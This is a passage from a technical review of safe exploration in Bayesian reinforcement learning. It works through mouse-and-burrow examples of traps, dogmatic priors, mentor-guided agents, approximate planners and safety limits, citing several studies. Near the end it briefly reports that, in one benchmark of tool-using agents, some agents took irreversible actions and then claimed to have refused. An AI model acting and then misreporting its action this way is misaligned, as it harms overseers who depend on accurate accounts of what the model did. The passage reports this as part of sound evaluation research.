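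Cohen and colleagues give an example of stopping that we can check by hand. Action 0 always gives a reward of 0.5. Action 1 gives a reward of 0 before some unknown step i and 1 from that step on. The agent's prior assigns a 50% chance that action 1 never starts giving a reward of 1, and a probability of 1/(2(i + 1)(i + 2)) that it starts at step i, which is 25% for step 0. The discount factor is 0.9.

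An agent that never tries action 1 earns 0.5 per step. If it tries action 1 once at step 0, it has a 25% chance of finding a reward of 1 that lasts forever. Otherwise it loses one step and goes back to action 0, which is worth 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The total value is

0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.45 = 0.5875

This is more than 0.5, so a Bayes-optimal agent won't simply stay with action 0 forever.

Now suppose the agent tries action 1 at step 100 and gets nothing. This rules out every world in which the reward had started by then. The probability that it will ever start is now 1/103, or just under 1%. Even if we generously assume that one more try would find the reward in all of those remaining worlds, trying again is worth at most

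(102/103) × 0.45 + 1/103 ≈ 0.455

This is less than 0.5, so the agent should go back to action 0. Action 0 reveals nothing about action 1, so the probability stays at 1/103 and the agent never tries action 1 again. By the same calculation, a failure at step 9 would already be enough to stop it permanently.

Action 1 can't kill this agent, which avoids it only because of the reward it would lose. By the definition used here, the agent is giving up rather than being cautious. Suppose instead that an unsuccessful try is always fatal, so that avoiding action 1 counts as caution. The first try is then worth only 0.25. Waiting improves the odds, because the reward becomes more likely to have started, but the chance of success never reaches 50%. A try is therefore always worth less than the 0.5 from action 0, and the Bayes-optimal agent never makes one. An asymptotically optimal agent has to try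 action 1, and if action 1 never starts giving reward, the agent is certain to die.

### Whether the demand is reasonable

Being "incapacitated" might not be so bad. A mouse in a sealed nest with plenty of food can't get itself killed, and most mice would do well there. Cohen and colleagues accept that nobody would call a chess program incapacitated just because it can't destroy itself. They argue that a person or an autopilot is different, because either could avoid every opportunity for self-destruction only by losing much of its ability to act. For example, they note that mental hospitals treat even pens as dangerous.

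The word "inaccessible" does seem too strong for some of the cases it covers. If the predators in a field gradually died out, death in a burrow could become "inaccessible" to a mouse that could still go anywhere. But that mouse wouldn't owe its survival to caution either. It would survive because the burrows had become safe, and it would have kept entering them even if they hadn't.

A more serious objection is that nobody needs an agent to succeed in every computable world. In an online discussion of *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, one reader pointed out that the laws of physics aren't going to change tomorrow, so a real agent doesn't have to prepare for that. A co-author replied that more realistic kinds of uncertainty still force an agent to choose between giving up knowledge and risking destruction.

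The co-author's reply holds even with only two possible worlds. The burrow is stocked in one and lethal in the other, and it looks and sounds the same from outside in both. A mouse that never enters falls short of the best policy in the first world, so the guarantee requires it to enter. It can't tell which world it is in, so it must also enter in the second, where it dies. The mouse must take the same risk infinitely often because of strange worlds with changing laws, but a single visit kills it if the burrow is lethal. The guarantee is compatible with caution if the mouse can find out from outside what the burrow contains, or if no possible burrow is better than home.

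Another reader asked why the paper recommends guidance from a mentor rather than just Bayes-optimality. The co-author answered that a Bayes-optimal agent handles the trade-off between learning and safety better than an asymptotically optimal one, but may still strike the wrong balance. A mentor's help would make the trade-off less severe, and the mentored agent could itself be Bayes-optimal. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), which studies agents that are part of the world they predict, still lists as an open problem how an agent can explore safely in a way that also corrects its mistaken beliefs.

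Other participants looked for a weaker guarantee that an agent could meet without being destroyed. One of them found it hard to avoid returning to expected reward. If we ask an agent to do well on average across plausible worlds, instead of in every possible world, we have to assign each world a probability, and those probabilities are a prior. The co-author pointed out that almost every policy is Bayes-optimal under some prior, including policies that never explore and policies that lead straight into a trap.

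## How the prior decides, and where a good one could come from

If almost any behaviour is optimal under some prior, then knowing that an agent is Bayes-optimal isn't enough to predict whether it will be cautious, or whether its caution will help it. The "Heaven or Hell" world of Plaut and colleagues shows how much depends on the prior, using a single choice.

### One choice and no clues

Suppose Heaven gives a reward of 1 per step, Hell gives 0, and the agent has T steps in all. The two possible worlds differ only in which of the two untried actions leads to Heaven.

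Suppose a learning rule takes action 1 with probability q. In the world where action 1 leads to Heaven, the rule loses (1 − q)(T − 1) on average compared with the best choice, and in the other world it loses q(T − 1). One of these losses is always at least half of T − 1. Tossing a coin therefore gives the smallest worst-case expected loss, but that loss still grows linearly with T. More computing power wouldn't help, because the agent has observed nothing when it chooses and can't go back.

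A Bayesian agent uses its prior to choose. If the prior gives 90% probability to the world where action 1 leads to Heaven, the agent takes action 1 and estimates a 10% chance of ending up in Hell. It makes the same choice with the same confidence even if the true odds are reversed and action 1 leads to Hell nine times in ten.

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* scores agents by their average reward over many worlds, weighted by a prior. If that prior puts 99.9% of its weight on one world where the first action leads to Heaven or Hell, every deterministic policy scores either above 0.999 or below 0.001. The thesis proves that, whatever prior we use for scoring, some agent that is Bayes-optimal under a different prior scores almost as badly as possible.

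Researchers who want a guarantee in worlds with traps often give the agent very strong advance knowledge. According to Plaut and colleagues, some assume that it knows which actions cause a catastrophe. Others assume that it knows one completely safe policy and that somebody resets it periodically. A prior over possible worlds is much weaker knowledge, so it is easier to supply but also easier to get wrong.

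### A prior that makes any habit optimal

A prior that rules nothing out does not guarantee that evidence will correct its mistakes. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved this in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. Among universal priors, which give some probability to every computable world, they constructed one that they call the dogmatic prior.

The construction starts with any universal prior, which we can call open-minded, and any policy that a computer program could follow, such as staying at home forever. It then adds one more world, which behaves exactly as the open-minded prior predicts until the agent departs from the policy. From then on, the agent's reward is always 0. For a small positive number ε, the dogmatic prior gives this extra world a probability of 1/(1 + ε) and leaves ε/(1 + ε) for the open-minded prior.

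Values again run from 0 to 1. The theorem covers any agent that has followed the policy so far. As long as the expected value of continuing is above ε under the open-minded prior, updated on what the agent has seen, the policy's next action is the only optimal one.

The proof compares following the policy with departing from it. Following the policy is worth the same in the extra world as under the open-minded prior, so it is worth more than ε. Departing from it is worth 0 in the extra world and at most 1 under the open-minded prior, so on average it is worth at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε.

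In the mouse example, four meals per step is again a reward of 1, so home is worth 0.25. With ε = 0.2, the mouse assigns an 83% chance to the extra world, where leaving home means zero reward forever. Even if leaving earned the highest possible reward under the open-minded prior, it would be worth only 0.17 overall, so the mouse stays. A night at home looks the same in the extra world as it does under the open-minded prior, so the 83% never changes.

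The mouse gives up the policy only if its prospects at home are already very poor. Suppose home yields 0.1 meals per step, which is worth 0.025. The mouse then leaves if leaving is worth more than 0.15 under the open-minded prior. It still thinks leaving will probably ruin it, but it has little to lose.

If the agent has a finite lifetime, it follows as a corollary that every policy is the only optimal one under some universal prior. A finite life has only finitely many possible histories, so we can choose an ε below the policy's expected value in all of them. The policy could be reckless. For example, a mouse that expects to lose everything unless it enters every burrow it finds will enter them all to avoid that loss.

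Leike and Hutter also constructed an "indifference prior", under which all policies are equally good for an agent with a finite lifetime. For the mouse, we can imagine that a hidden coin toss at every step decides whether "enter" and "stay" swap their effects. A mouse that tries to stay at home is then as likely to end up in the burrow as one that tries to enter. The tosses are independent, so the mouse can't learn to predict them, and it has no reason to be cautious. Leike and Hutter call this construction unnatural, partly because it works only for a lifetime fixed in advance.

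A bad prior does much less damage to an agent that only makes predictions. Leike and Hutter note that, for a standard method of predicting sequences, replacing one universal prior with another of the usual kind changes the total number of errors by at most a constant. A forecaster sees tomorrow's weather whatever it predicted today, but the mouse sees only the results of its own actions, so it learns to predict those correctly and may stay wrong forever about everything else.

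### When caution becomes paralysis

These priors are deliberately extreme, and nobody would choose one for a real agent. But a much milder prior can also leave a Bayes-optimal agent stuck. The mouse, for example, refused a safe burrow that it had no way to check.

That mouse did much better when it could listen at the entrance first. The dogmatic mouse can't do this, because walking to the entrance already departs from its policy, and it expects to lose everything at the first step. Caution is useful while the agent believes it can check from somewhere safe. If checking is as dangerous as entering the burrow under its prior, the same calculation leads it to stay home for life.

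An agent that is unsure about its own future behaviour can get stuck in another way. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* studies agents that predict their own actions along with everything else. Such an agent can treat its own choice as evidence about which world it is in. It might believe that agents who leave home tend to live in worlds with low rewards, and so stay home even if it doesn't think leaving causes any harm.

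Extra exploration, such as Thompson sampling, would eventually correct these beliefs but would also lead the agent into real traps. The alternative is to start with a better prior.

### What one life can teach

A good prior has to give roughly the right odds that a state is lethal. It also has to describe how dangers are connected, since a safe visit to one burrow is evidence about the others only if they share a danger.

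The mouse can't learn the odds of dying from its own experience, which never includes its own death. The mouse itself could have experienced the nine safe outcomes behind its Beta(1, 9) prior, but the one lethal outcome must come from somewhere else.

It can learn something from narrow escapes. Plaut and colleagues give the example of a person who becomes more careful with food after serious food poisoning, and they note that their own model leaves out this kind of learning.

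A Bayesian agent can learn this way if its prior connects injury with death. Suppose half of all fields are dangerous. In a dangerous field, each visit to a burrow kills the mouse 20% of the time and wounds it 40% of the time. In the other fields, a visit never kills the mouse and wounds it only 5% of the time. The mouse's first visit therefore carries a 10% risk of death. If it comes back wounded, there is an 89% chance that the field is dangerous, and the risk on its next visit is 18%. If it comes back unharmed, the risk is 6%. A wounded mouse that noticed only that it had survived would lower its estimate of the risk to 9%.

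So an agent can learn about death without dying, but only if it already knows which lesser harms tend to accompany death. It can't learn this way about a danger that gives no warning.

### Learning from other animals' deaths

Through natural selection, deaths change which inherited tendencies are common, because animals that die early leave fewer descendants. Suppose some mice inherit a tendency to enter burrows and others a tendency to stay at home, and each kind has offspring in proportion to the food it can expect. In the earlier example with γ = 0.99 and a 40% risk, entering is worth 83.5 meals and staying is worth 100. If the two kinds start out equally common, the mice that enter make up 14% of the population after ten generations and less than 3% after twenty. At a 10% risk, entering is worth 125 meals, and the mice that enter make up about 90% after ten generations.

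This is the same arithmetic as Bayes' rule, with each kind's share of the population in place of a probability and its number of offspring in place of the likelihood of the evidence. The lineage can adjust to a lethal burrow even if every mouse that enters it dies.

Selection acts on behaviour, though, and the behaviour it favours may not match an accurate prior. Suppose snakes occupy every burrow in one generation out of ten and none in the other nine. The average risk is still 10%, and a mouse that enters can still expect 125 meals. But the first bad generation kills all the mice that enter, and the chance of avoiding a bad generation for twenty generations is only 12%. In the long run, only mice that stay at home have descendants. They are more cautious than they would be if they knew the true odds and maximised their own expected reward.

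Inherited caution also reflects the dangers ancestors faced. If the snakes have gone, the mouse may avoid good burrows for no reason, and if a new predator has arrived, the mouse may not recognise it. A lineage also can't learn about extinction this way, because a surviving species has no extinctions in its past, just as a living mouse has no deaths in its record.

An animal can get more recent information by watching others. Suppose a mouse with the Beta(1, 9) prior watches ten other mice enter similar burrows, and three of them die. Its belief becomes Beta(4, 16), and its estimate of the risk rises from 10% to 20%. To learn this, the mouse has to know which mice went in as well as which came out. If it saw only the seven survivors and didn't know about the other three, its belief would become Beta(1, 16) and its estimate would fall to 6%.

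It also needs some of the others to behave differently from itself. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves that, in any environment with several agents, any set of deterministic policies can be stable, in the sense that there are beliefs that make each agent's policy its best choice and that nothing the agents observe will contradict. For example, every mouse in a field could stay at home because it thinks that leaving is fatal, and none would ever see another mouse leave and survive.

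### What an expert's example leaves out

A young mouse may not be able to solve the problem by copying an experienced one, because copying can fail when the expert knows something that the learner doesn't. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) examines why this happens.

They used a version of a standard problem with two doors. Behind one is gold, worth 10, and behind the other is a tiger, which costs 100. Listening costs 1 and gives a clue about where the tiger is. The expert already knows, so it walks straight to the gold and never listens. A learner that copies the expert sees it choose each door about equally often and picks one at random, for an average loss of 45. If listening is perfectly reliable, a learner that listens first and then opens the right door gains 9. (Both figures leave out discounting.)

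Their method uses the expert's choices to estimate the rewards, then plans as a Bayes-optimal agent that doesn't know where the tiger is. But the expert never listened, so its choices are consistent with a small, large or disastrous penalty for listening. Vuorio and colleagues point out that expert data doesn't show which states are safe to explore, and that the problem can't be solved without prior information about the penalty for exploring.

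They therefore supplied that cost as a separate prior, in which listening is worth k times the best possible reward. When k was low, the agent listened too little. As k rose towards 1, it listened more and found the gold more often, but at k = 1 it listened forever and never opened a door. In a larger maze, an agent without this prior started by picking a door at random. Intermediate values of k led to about the same exploration as rewards the researchers had set by hand.

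The designers also told the agent where exploring was possible. They suggest that, in a practical problem, such places could be found by looking at behaviour that is safe but not expert. For the young mouse, that would mean watching animals that hesitate, listen and turn back. If it watches only a confident adult, it learns which burrows the adult uses, but not whether the adult avoids the others because they are deadly or because it doesn't need them.

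Besides setting an example, human parents try to make a child's surroundings nearly safe to explore, as Cohen and colleagues note, so that the child may break an arm but not its neck. By the time this protection ends, the child's beliefs should be accurate enough to recognise which unknown things are too dangerous to try. The parents supply a prior, partly by telling the child things and partly by letting it make mistakes it can recover from.

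### Asking a mentor

A mentor can also supply the missing knowledge when the agent needs it. In "Heaven or Hell", one question to someone who knows the right action is enough. The theoretical questions are how an agent can do well without asking for help forever, and what the mentor has to be like.

Vanessa Kosoy's *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* gave an early answer for a Bayesian agent in a world with a limited number of states and hypotheses about it. According to Cohen and colleagues, the agent takes an action in a given state only if it has seen the mentor take that action there. The mentor must never take an unsafe action and must have some chance of taking the best one, but it doesn't have to be an expert. Plaut and colleagues report that the agent's average regret then goes to zero as its discount factor approaches 1, so it can end up doing better than its mentor. The bound on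 its regret grows in proportion to the number of states, which makes the method a poor fit for a world where situations rarely repeat.

Cohen and colleagues designed their agent, Mentee, for all computable worlds. Most of the time, Mentee takes whatever action has the highest expected reward under its beliefs. Sometimes it hands control to the mentor and watches, which is more likely when it expects to learn a lot about the world or about how the mentor behaves. Inq chooses its expeditions the same way but carries them out itself.

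They proved that Mentee's probability of deferring goes to zero and that, in the long run, its policy is at least as good as the mentor's. Mentee starts with a finite amount to learn, so the mentor can't remain informative forever. Once Mentee can predict the results of following the mentor, it can detect whether its own plans have lower value. The proof assumes that Mentee assigns positive probability to the mentor's true policy and that its planning horizon stays bounded.

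A mentor of this kind could free the dogmatic mouse. Mentee decides whether to defer based on how much it expects to learn, ignoring how much reward it expects to lose, so it would let the mentor lead it out of the house even while it thought leaving was probably fatal. The first meal outside would rule out the extra world.

Mentee did better than the three asymptotically optimal agents in the grid with traps. It also earned more than its mentor, which avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random, and it deferred to the mentor on only about 7% of steps. But Cohen and colleagues guarantee only that Mentee's exploration is as safe as the mentor. When Mentee acts by itself, it may mistake a deadly action for a good one, and again only the prior protects it. The guarantee also compares Mentee with how the mentor would do from Mentee's current situation, so Mentee still satisfies it after dying.

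In 2020, Cohen and Hutter described a more pessimistic agent that also has a mentor. It chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across a set of the worlds it finds most probable. They proved that a sufficiently pessimistic agent is very unlikely to cause a kind of event that has never happened before, provided the true world is among those it considers possible. Planning for the worst world is a danger term, although it would have no effect on an agent that knew which world it was in. Plaut and colleagues place this work among methods that focus on safety and measure reward only from the state the agent has ended up in.

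### Knowing when to ask

Plaut and colleagues judged their own agent by a stricter standard. They compared its total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point, with each following its own path. If the mentor goes to Heaven and the agent goes to Hell, the agent's regret is T − 1. They proved that regret and the number of questions can both grow more slowly than time, so the average regret per step and the rate of asking go to zero.

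The agent treats each situation as a point in a space, where similar situations lie close together. At each step, an ordinary learning algorithm proposes an action. The agent then looks for a nearby earlier situation in which the mentor chose the same action. If it finds one, it usually takes the proposed action. Otherwise, it asks the mentor and does what the mentor does. It also occasionally asks at random to keep the learning algorithm up to date.

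This works because of an assumption called local generalisation. If the mentor's action was right in one situation, then taking it in another increases the chance of disaster by at most a constant times the distance between the two. A mistake in a familiar situation is therefore only slightly dangerous. The agent also can't keep meeting unfamiliar situations, because each question it asks the mentor makes the area around that situation familiar. With the right definition of "nearby", the total extra risk of catastrophe shrinks towards zero as the agent's planned lifetime grows.

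The agent needs no prior over worlds and never has to see a reward. But both bounds grow roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Over a million steps, leaving out constants and logarithms, the bound on questions is about 32,000 when n is 1 and about 530,000 when n is 10. Plaut and colleagues call the bounds "only barely sublinear" for large n. They expect that giving the agent recorded examples at the start could improve the bounds greatly, because it would no longer have to learn everything by asking.

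The proof also assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn, that the agent can observe its situation fully, and that it can measure distances perfectly. The mentor doesn't have to be optimal, but the agent is only guaranteed to do about as well as the mentor.

Plaut and colleagues describe their agent as having no prior knowledge of its environment, yet local generalisation is knowledge about the environment. They cite a proof that avoiding catastrophe is impossible without local generalisation, even with a mentor. With a mentor, the agent doesn't have to know in advance which burrows are lethal, but it still has to know which are alike. If it treats a burrow with fresh snake tracks outside as much the same as one without them, it will go in without asking the mentor.

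## Whether approximate Bayesian planners stay cautious

A mouse with an accurate prior can in principle use the Bellman equation over beliefs to decide what to do, but the number of cases it must consider grows exponentially with how far ahead it looks. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues count the cases for a world with |S| states in which any state can follow any other. Each step has |S| possible outcomes, each leading to a different belief, so there are |S|^t combinations of state and belief t steps ahead. At γ = 0.99, meals hundreds of steps away still matter, but even with only four states there are about a million combinations after 10 steps and a trillion after 20.

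Practical planners therefore leave something out, and whether the mouse stays cautious depends on what it is.

### Sampling possible futures

Guez, Silver and Dayan (2012), in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search*, introduced Bayes-adaptive Monte-Carlo planning (BAMCP), which estimates the value of each action by simulating many possible futures. At the start of each simulation, the planner draws one world from its current belief, and a simulated mouse then lives in that world. The planner records the results in a tree, where each branching point is a history of actions and observations. At a point it has visited before, it picks the action with the highest

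Q(s, h, a) + c√(log N(s, h) / N(s, h, a))

Q is the average reward that followed action a in earlier simulations with the same state s and history h. N(s, h) is the number of visits to that state and history, and N(s, h, a) is the number of times the planner chose a there. The second term makes the search return to actions it has rarely tried. When a simulation reaches a new history, the planner adds it to the tree and simulates the rest with a simple, partly random policy (a "rollout"). It then updates the averages along the path. When planning time runs out, the real mouse takes the action with the highest average.

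The planner never applies Bayes' rule inside a simulation, but the tree accounts for learning. Suppose the burrow has a 40% chance of being lethal, and the simulated mouse listens first in 1,000 simulations. The burrow is lethal in about 400 of them, and in 200 of those the mouse hears a noise. The other 800 simulations continue from "silence", and the burrow is lethal in 200 of them. The risk at that point in the tree is therefore 25%, the same as Bayes' rule gives.

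Guez and colleagues proved that BAMCP's estimate converges to the Bayes-optimal value, to within a chosen precision, if c is large enough. With unlimited time, the planner's estimate therefore still accounts for the risk of death. In their tests, BAMCP ran between 10 and 10,000 simulations. It earned 965 in a standard maze, while the bonus method BEB earned 185, but none of the standard test worlds, including the maze, had lethal states.

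### Deaths too rare to simulate

If entering a burrow has a 1% chance of killing the mouse, there is a 60% chance that 50 simulated entries will include no deaths (0.99^50 = 0.605). When that happens, the planner treats the burrow as perfectly safe.

For the burrow in the earlier examples, this mistake is harmless. At γ = 0.99 the Bayes-optimal mouse accepts any risk up to 28%, so it would enter at a 1% risk anyway. At a 40% risk, the chance that 50 simulated entries include no deaths is less than one in 100 billion. Near 28% the planner may well choose wrongly, but the two options are worth almost the same there.

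Missing a rare death matters when the gain from exploring is small. Suppose a crevice holds a seed that gives the mouse 1.5 meals on this step instead of the 1 it would get at home, with a 1% chance of death. Staying is worth 100 meals and taking the seed is worth 99.5, so the Bayes-optimal mouse stays at home. If none of a planner's simulations ends in death, it values the seed at 100.5 and takes it. A single death in 50 simulations lowers its estimate to 98.5, so it stays. The planner makes the wrong choice 60% of the time with 50 simulations, 12% of the time with 500 and almost never with 5,000.

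Each mistake loses the mouse only half a meal on average, but the losses add up. If the mouse gets the same offer at every step, and each time runs 50 new simulations that assume it will stay at home afterwards, its future is worth about 81 meals instead of 100.

The other dangerous case is a death that does far more harm than the loss of the agent's own reward. Suppose a designer adds a penalty of 10,000 meals for dying, and the risk is 0.1%. The expected penalty is 10 meals, but 95% of the time none of the planner's 50 simulations will include a death, so the danger term won't affect its choice. The designer could instead make the planner simulate lethal worlds more often than they occur and give each one a correspondingly smaller weight.

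Sampling can also make the mouse too timid. At a 10% risk, with only one chance to enter, entering is worth 125 meals and staying is worth 100, so the mouse should go in. But one time in ten, the first simulated entry ends in death, and the planner's average for entering is then 0. Guez and colleagues used c = 3 in their tests. With rewards counted in meals, that makes the search term for an action tried once only about 9 after 10,000 simulations, so the planner never simulates entering again. Their proof suggests a c above the highest reward divided by 1 − γ, which is 300 here and would soon make the planner simulate entering again. The search term works like an optimism bonus, but it is safe to make it large because the extra risks are taken only in simulation.

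### Looking only a few steps ahead

BAMCP stops each simulation when the remaining rewards are too heavily discounted to matter. For a mouse that can earn 3 meals per step at γ = 0.99, that happens after 568 steps if the cut-off is 0.01 meals. Planners that check every branch of the tree have to stop much sooner.

A short horizon makes the mouse reckless about immediate rewards. If it counts only the meals in the next H steps, without discounting, it will judge the seed in the crevice worth the 1% risk of death whenever H is below 50. Its plan uses the true probability of death but underestimates how much life it would lose.

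When the reward comes later, a short horizon makes the mouse more cautious instead. A mouse looking ten steps ahead accepts a 24% risk to enter the burrow that may hold a store, while one looking three steps ahead accepts only 12%. A mouse looking two steps ahead gains nothing by entering even a safe burrow, because it has no time to enjoy what it finds.

Ghavamzadeh and colleagues note that such a search needs a default value for the situations where it stops. That value can restore the missing caution. If the planner assigns 100 future meals to a living mouse and none to a dead one, even a one-step search rejects the seed. If the default value is just the next reward, the planner counts the mouse's death as almost no loss.

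BAMCP's rollouts have a similar weakness early in a search. Guez and colleagues used rollouts that act at random half the time. If a simulated mouse is near a burrow that kills on 40% of visits, and on half its steps it chooses at random between entering and staying put, it has a 10% chance of dying per step. The estimated value of its life is then about 9 meals instead of 100, which makes a 1% risk of death look worth taking for half a meal. The estimate improves as the search tree grows and better choices replace the random ones.

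### Planning without future learning

Planning takes less computation if it assumes the mouse's belief will never change, as BEB does before adding its bonus. *Bayesian Exploration Networks* calls this the myopic approximation. It still accounts for the average risk of death, so a mouse whose only options are to enter or stay put will still make the right choice.

The myopic approximation leaves out the value of checking, so the mouse is too timid when the risk is large and too bold when it is small. It stays at home at a 40% risk and walks straight in at 5%, although checking first would be better in both cases.

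Another shortcut is to assume the opposite, that all uncertainty will disappear after the next action. The planner calculates what each action would be worth if the mouse knew which possible world it was in, then averages over those worlds. Suppose the burrow can't be lethal and has a 20% chance of holding a store. This planner values entering now at 139.2 meals, as before, but values staying at 139.6, because it assumes the mouse will know by the next step whether the trip is worthwhile. The mouse stays at home, learns nothing and repeats the mistake at every step. It never enters a burrow of this kind, whether or not the burrow could be lethal, so its behaviour isn't caution.

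*Bayesian Exploration Networks* analyses a related agent that mixes the policies that would be best in each possible world. In its version of the tiger problem, one door hides a tiger and the other hides gold. The reward is −500 for opening the tiger's door, 10 for opening the gold's door and −1 for listening, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. An agent that knew where the tiger was would never listen, so a mixture of such agents never listens either and opens a door at random. Its expected return is −155 (the published proof gives −27.5 because of an arithmetic slip). An agent that listened forever would do better, with a return of −10.

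The same work tested this on a 7 × 7 grid with four victims to rescue and eight hazards, where an agent could listen for clues. After training on similar grids, an agent that planned for future learning rescued every victim in a new grid and avoided the hazards. A version that ignored its history hit hazards repeatedly. Hitting a hazard didn't end the run, so the experiment tested whether agents would check for clues, not whether they would avoid death.

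Ghavamzadeh and colleagues also describe a 1999 method that looks one step ahead and gives each action a bonus equal to the expected gain from learning its true value. For a mouse with one chance to enter at a 40% risk, there is a 12% chance that the burrow turns out to be worth 200 meals more than home, so the bonus is 24 meals. This raises the value of entering from 83.5 to 107.5, and the mouse goes in. The highest risk at which it enters rises from 28% to 44%, because the ordinary value of entering already includes the chance of finding the store and the bonus counts it again. The bonus for listening includes only what the mouse would learn about the value of listening, not what it would learn about entering. The method can still do well where nothing is lethal. It earned 818 in the maze where BAMCP earned 965.

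### Planning done in advance by training

Meta-reinforcement learning (meta-RL) does most of the work before the agent meets a new task. A designer trains a neural network on many different worlds, called tasks, so that it learns how to learn in a new one. Beck and colleagues define the goal as maximizing average reward over the distribution of training tasks. If the network can use its whole history in a task, this is also the goal of the Bayes-optimal policy, with the training distribution as the prior. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Hoppmann and Scholz, 2026) also describes the knowledge from training as a prior for each new task.

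RL², an early method of this type, stores its history in a recurrent network's memory and has no explicit belief. VariBAD learns to summarise the history as a belief about a small set of hidden variables and chooses actions based on that belief. *Bayesian Exploration Networks* points out that VariBAD is Bayesian about only some of its model, so it doesn't become Bayes-optimal even with unlimited training. The paper proposes a network that does become Bayes-optimal with unlimited training, by learning how uncertain the value of each action is. It also notes that methods like RL² need a designer who can generate worlds from the prior, which is rarely possible for the real world.

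Whichever method we choose, a mouse trained only in fields where nothing kills has no reason to be cautious. Entering unknown burrows was beneficial on average, so training reinforced it. A noise from inside doesn't signal danger to the mouse if no noise in training came before a death. Its prior gives lethal burrows zero probability, though the network may behave unpredictably when it meets one. Beck and colleagues warn that trained agents can fail when test tasks differ from the training tasks, especially when the two sets don't overlap.

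If the training fields include lethal burrows, the network can learn from fatal mistakes, which a living mouse can't do. The simulated mouse dies, but the designer keeps adjusting the network, much as natural selection adjusts a lineage. However, the training set can miss rare dangers. If one burrow in 1,000 is lethal, a training set of 1,000 burrows has a 37% chance of containing no lethal ones.

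How an agent explores also depends on its training. *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* (2025) reports that agents trained only to collect reward learned to explore if the same environment recurred during training and the agent had enough memory. When environments recurred less often, performance fell sharply. The agents still explored even when their training gave no weight to rewards in later episodes. Exploration that looks like planning to gain knowledge for later use may therefore have another cause, and the same could be true of apparent caution.

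### Adding a limit to trained agents

Recent work on safe meta-RL has mostly added an explicit safety measure instead of relying on the training distribution. Li, Tang and Azizan (2026), in *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability*, train a second value function that estimates the probability of never entering an unsafe state. It depends on both the agent's physical state and its belief, and obeys its own Bellman equation:

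V_safe(s, b) = g(s) × max over a of Σ P(o | s, b, a) V_safe(s′, b′)

Here g(s) is 1 if the current state is safe and 0 if it isn't, and o is what the agent observes next. The equation doesn't include reward. At a 40% risk, entering the burrow at once has a safety value of 60%. Listening for up to five steps, and entering only if all are silent, has a safety value of almost 99%. The mouse enters from the same place in both cases, but with a different belief. Staying at home has a safety value of 100%, so an agent that maximised safety alone would never leave. Li and colleagues use the safety value to restrict which actions a reward-seeking policy may take, so the safety value is a danger term.

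In *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Moeini, Kwon and colleagues (2025) trained an agent with a cost budget to adapt to new tasks using only its history, with no further changes to its network. During training, the agent lost reward whenever its expected cost in an episode exceeded the budget. The same trained agent behaved more conservatively when given a smaller budget, including in tasks where the goals and obstacles were in different places from those in training. The main comparison methods also received the costs, so the comparison doesn't show how cautious an agent trained on reward alone would have been. A limit on average cost is also weak protection against death, because a budget of 0.01 deaths per episode permits an average of one death every 100 episodes.

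### Language models and acts they can't undo

Language-model agents have no stated prior, so we can't compare their choices with a Bayes-optimal policy in the same way. Tests with irreversible actions can at least show whether the agents recognise a trap when given the rules.

*Seen Is Set in Stone* (Zhang, 2026) uses 60 worlds in which reading a record can be a trap. The agent can read records and then travel back in time once to change something, but whatever it has read stays true. If it reads the wrong record, it can no longer change the fact it needs to change. A program computes the best play in each world. DeepSeek Flash rarely read the trap record. Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-4o-mini read it in a quarter to three-quarters of episodes, and succeeded less often as a result.

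Except for GPT-4o-mini, the models that fell into the trap played optimally when reading locked nothing. After reading a trap record, they almost always gave up on the change or tried it while saying that it would fail. A one-sentence reminder in the rules prevented between a third and a half of their trap readings, and repeating it on every record prevented most of them. These models could work out what a record would lock, but without a reminder they didn't reliably check each action for irreversible effects before taking it. A better prior over hazards wouldn't have helped, since the rules already described the hazard.

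*AgentAbstain* (2026) tests whether agents that use software tools recognise when they shouldn't act. It checks the agent's recorded actions as well as its final message, because some agents took an irreversible action and then claimed to have refused, and would have been counted as cautious based on the message alone.

A failure to explore isn't evidence of caution either. *Failing to Explore* (2026) gave language models three tasks with a fixed number of interactions and found that they consistently explored too little and settled on an answer too soon. Running several attempts in parallel or having the models summarise their progress regularly improved the results. Such a model might leave a burrow unvisited because it had stopped searching.

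### An accurate prior with an explicit limit

*Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning* (Mitta, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2023), an older experiment, separates the effect of the prior from that of a risk limit. It combined one learner that maximised reward with another that limited risk. The second learner kept a belief about where each action leads, estimated the risk of reaching an unsafe state within two steps, and blocked any action whose risk was above a set limit. The estimate included a margin for uncertainty, which shrank as the agent revisited a state. If every action was over the limit, the agent had to choose among those with the lowest expected risk.

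The agent had to cross a slippery bridge on a 20 × 20 grid, and entering an unsafe square ended the episode with no reward. Each move went in the intended direction 96% of the time and in another random direction the rest of the time. The "accurate" prior matched these odds and was equivalent to 100 observations of each action. The "weak" prior was equivalent to 16 observations and exaggerated the chance of slipping. The "uninformed" prior treated every outcome as equally likely. The table gives averages over ten agents, each with five possible actions.

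| Prior | Risk limit | Episodes | Crossings | Unsafe entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformed | 33% | 500 | 404.3 | 54.2 |
| Uninformed | 1% | 1,500 | 506.0 | 417.9 |
| Weak | 33% | 500 | 424.3 | 32.1 |
| Weak | 1% | 500 | 384.6 | 0.5 |
| Accurate | 1% | 500 | 407.4 | 14.4 |
| Accurate | 0.33% | 500 | 421.3 | 1.1 |

At the 1% limit, the agent with the accurate prior entered unsafe squares almost 30 times as often as the agent with the weak prior. Mitta and colleagues explain that when an agent next to an unsafe square moves away from it, the true chance of slipping in is 1%. The agent with the accurate prior estimated this chance correctly and was willing to walk beside unsafe squares, while the agent with the weak prior estimated it at 6.25% and kept its distance. With the stricter limit, the agent with the accurate prior also kept its distance and was nearly always safe.

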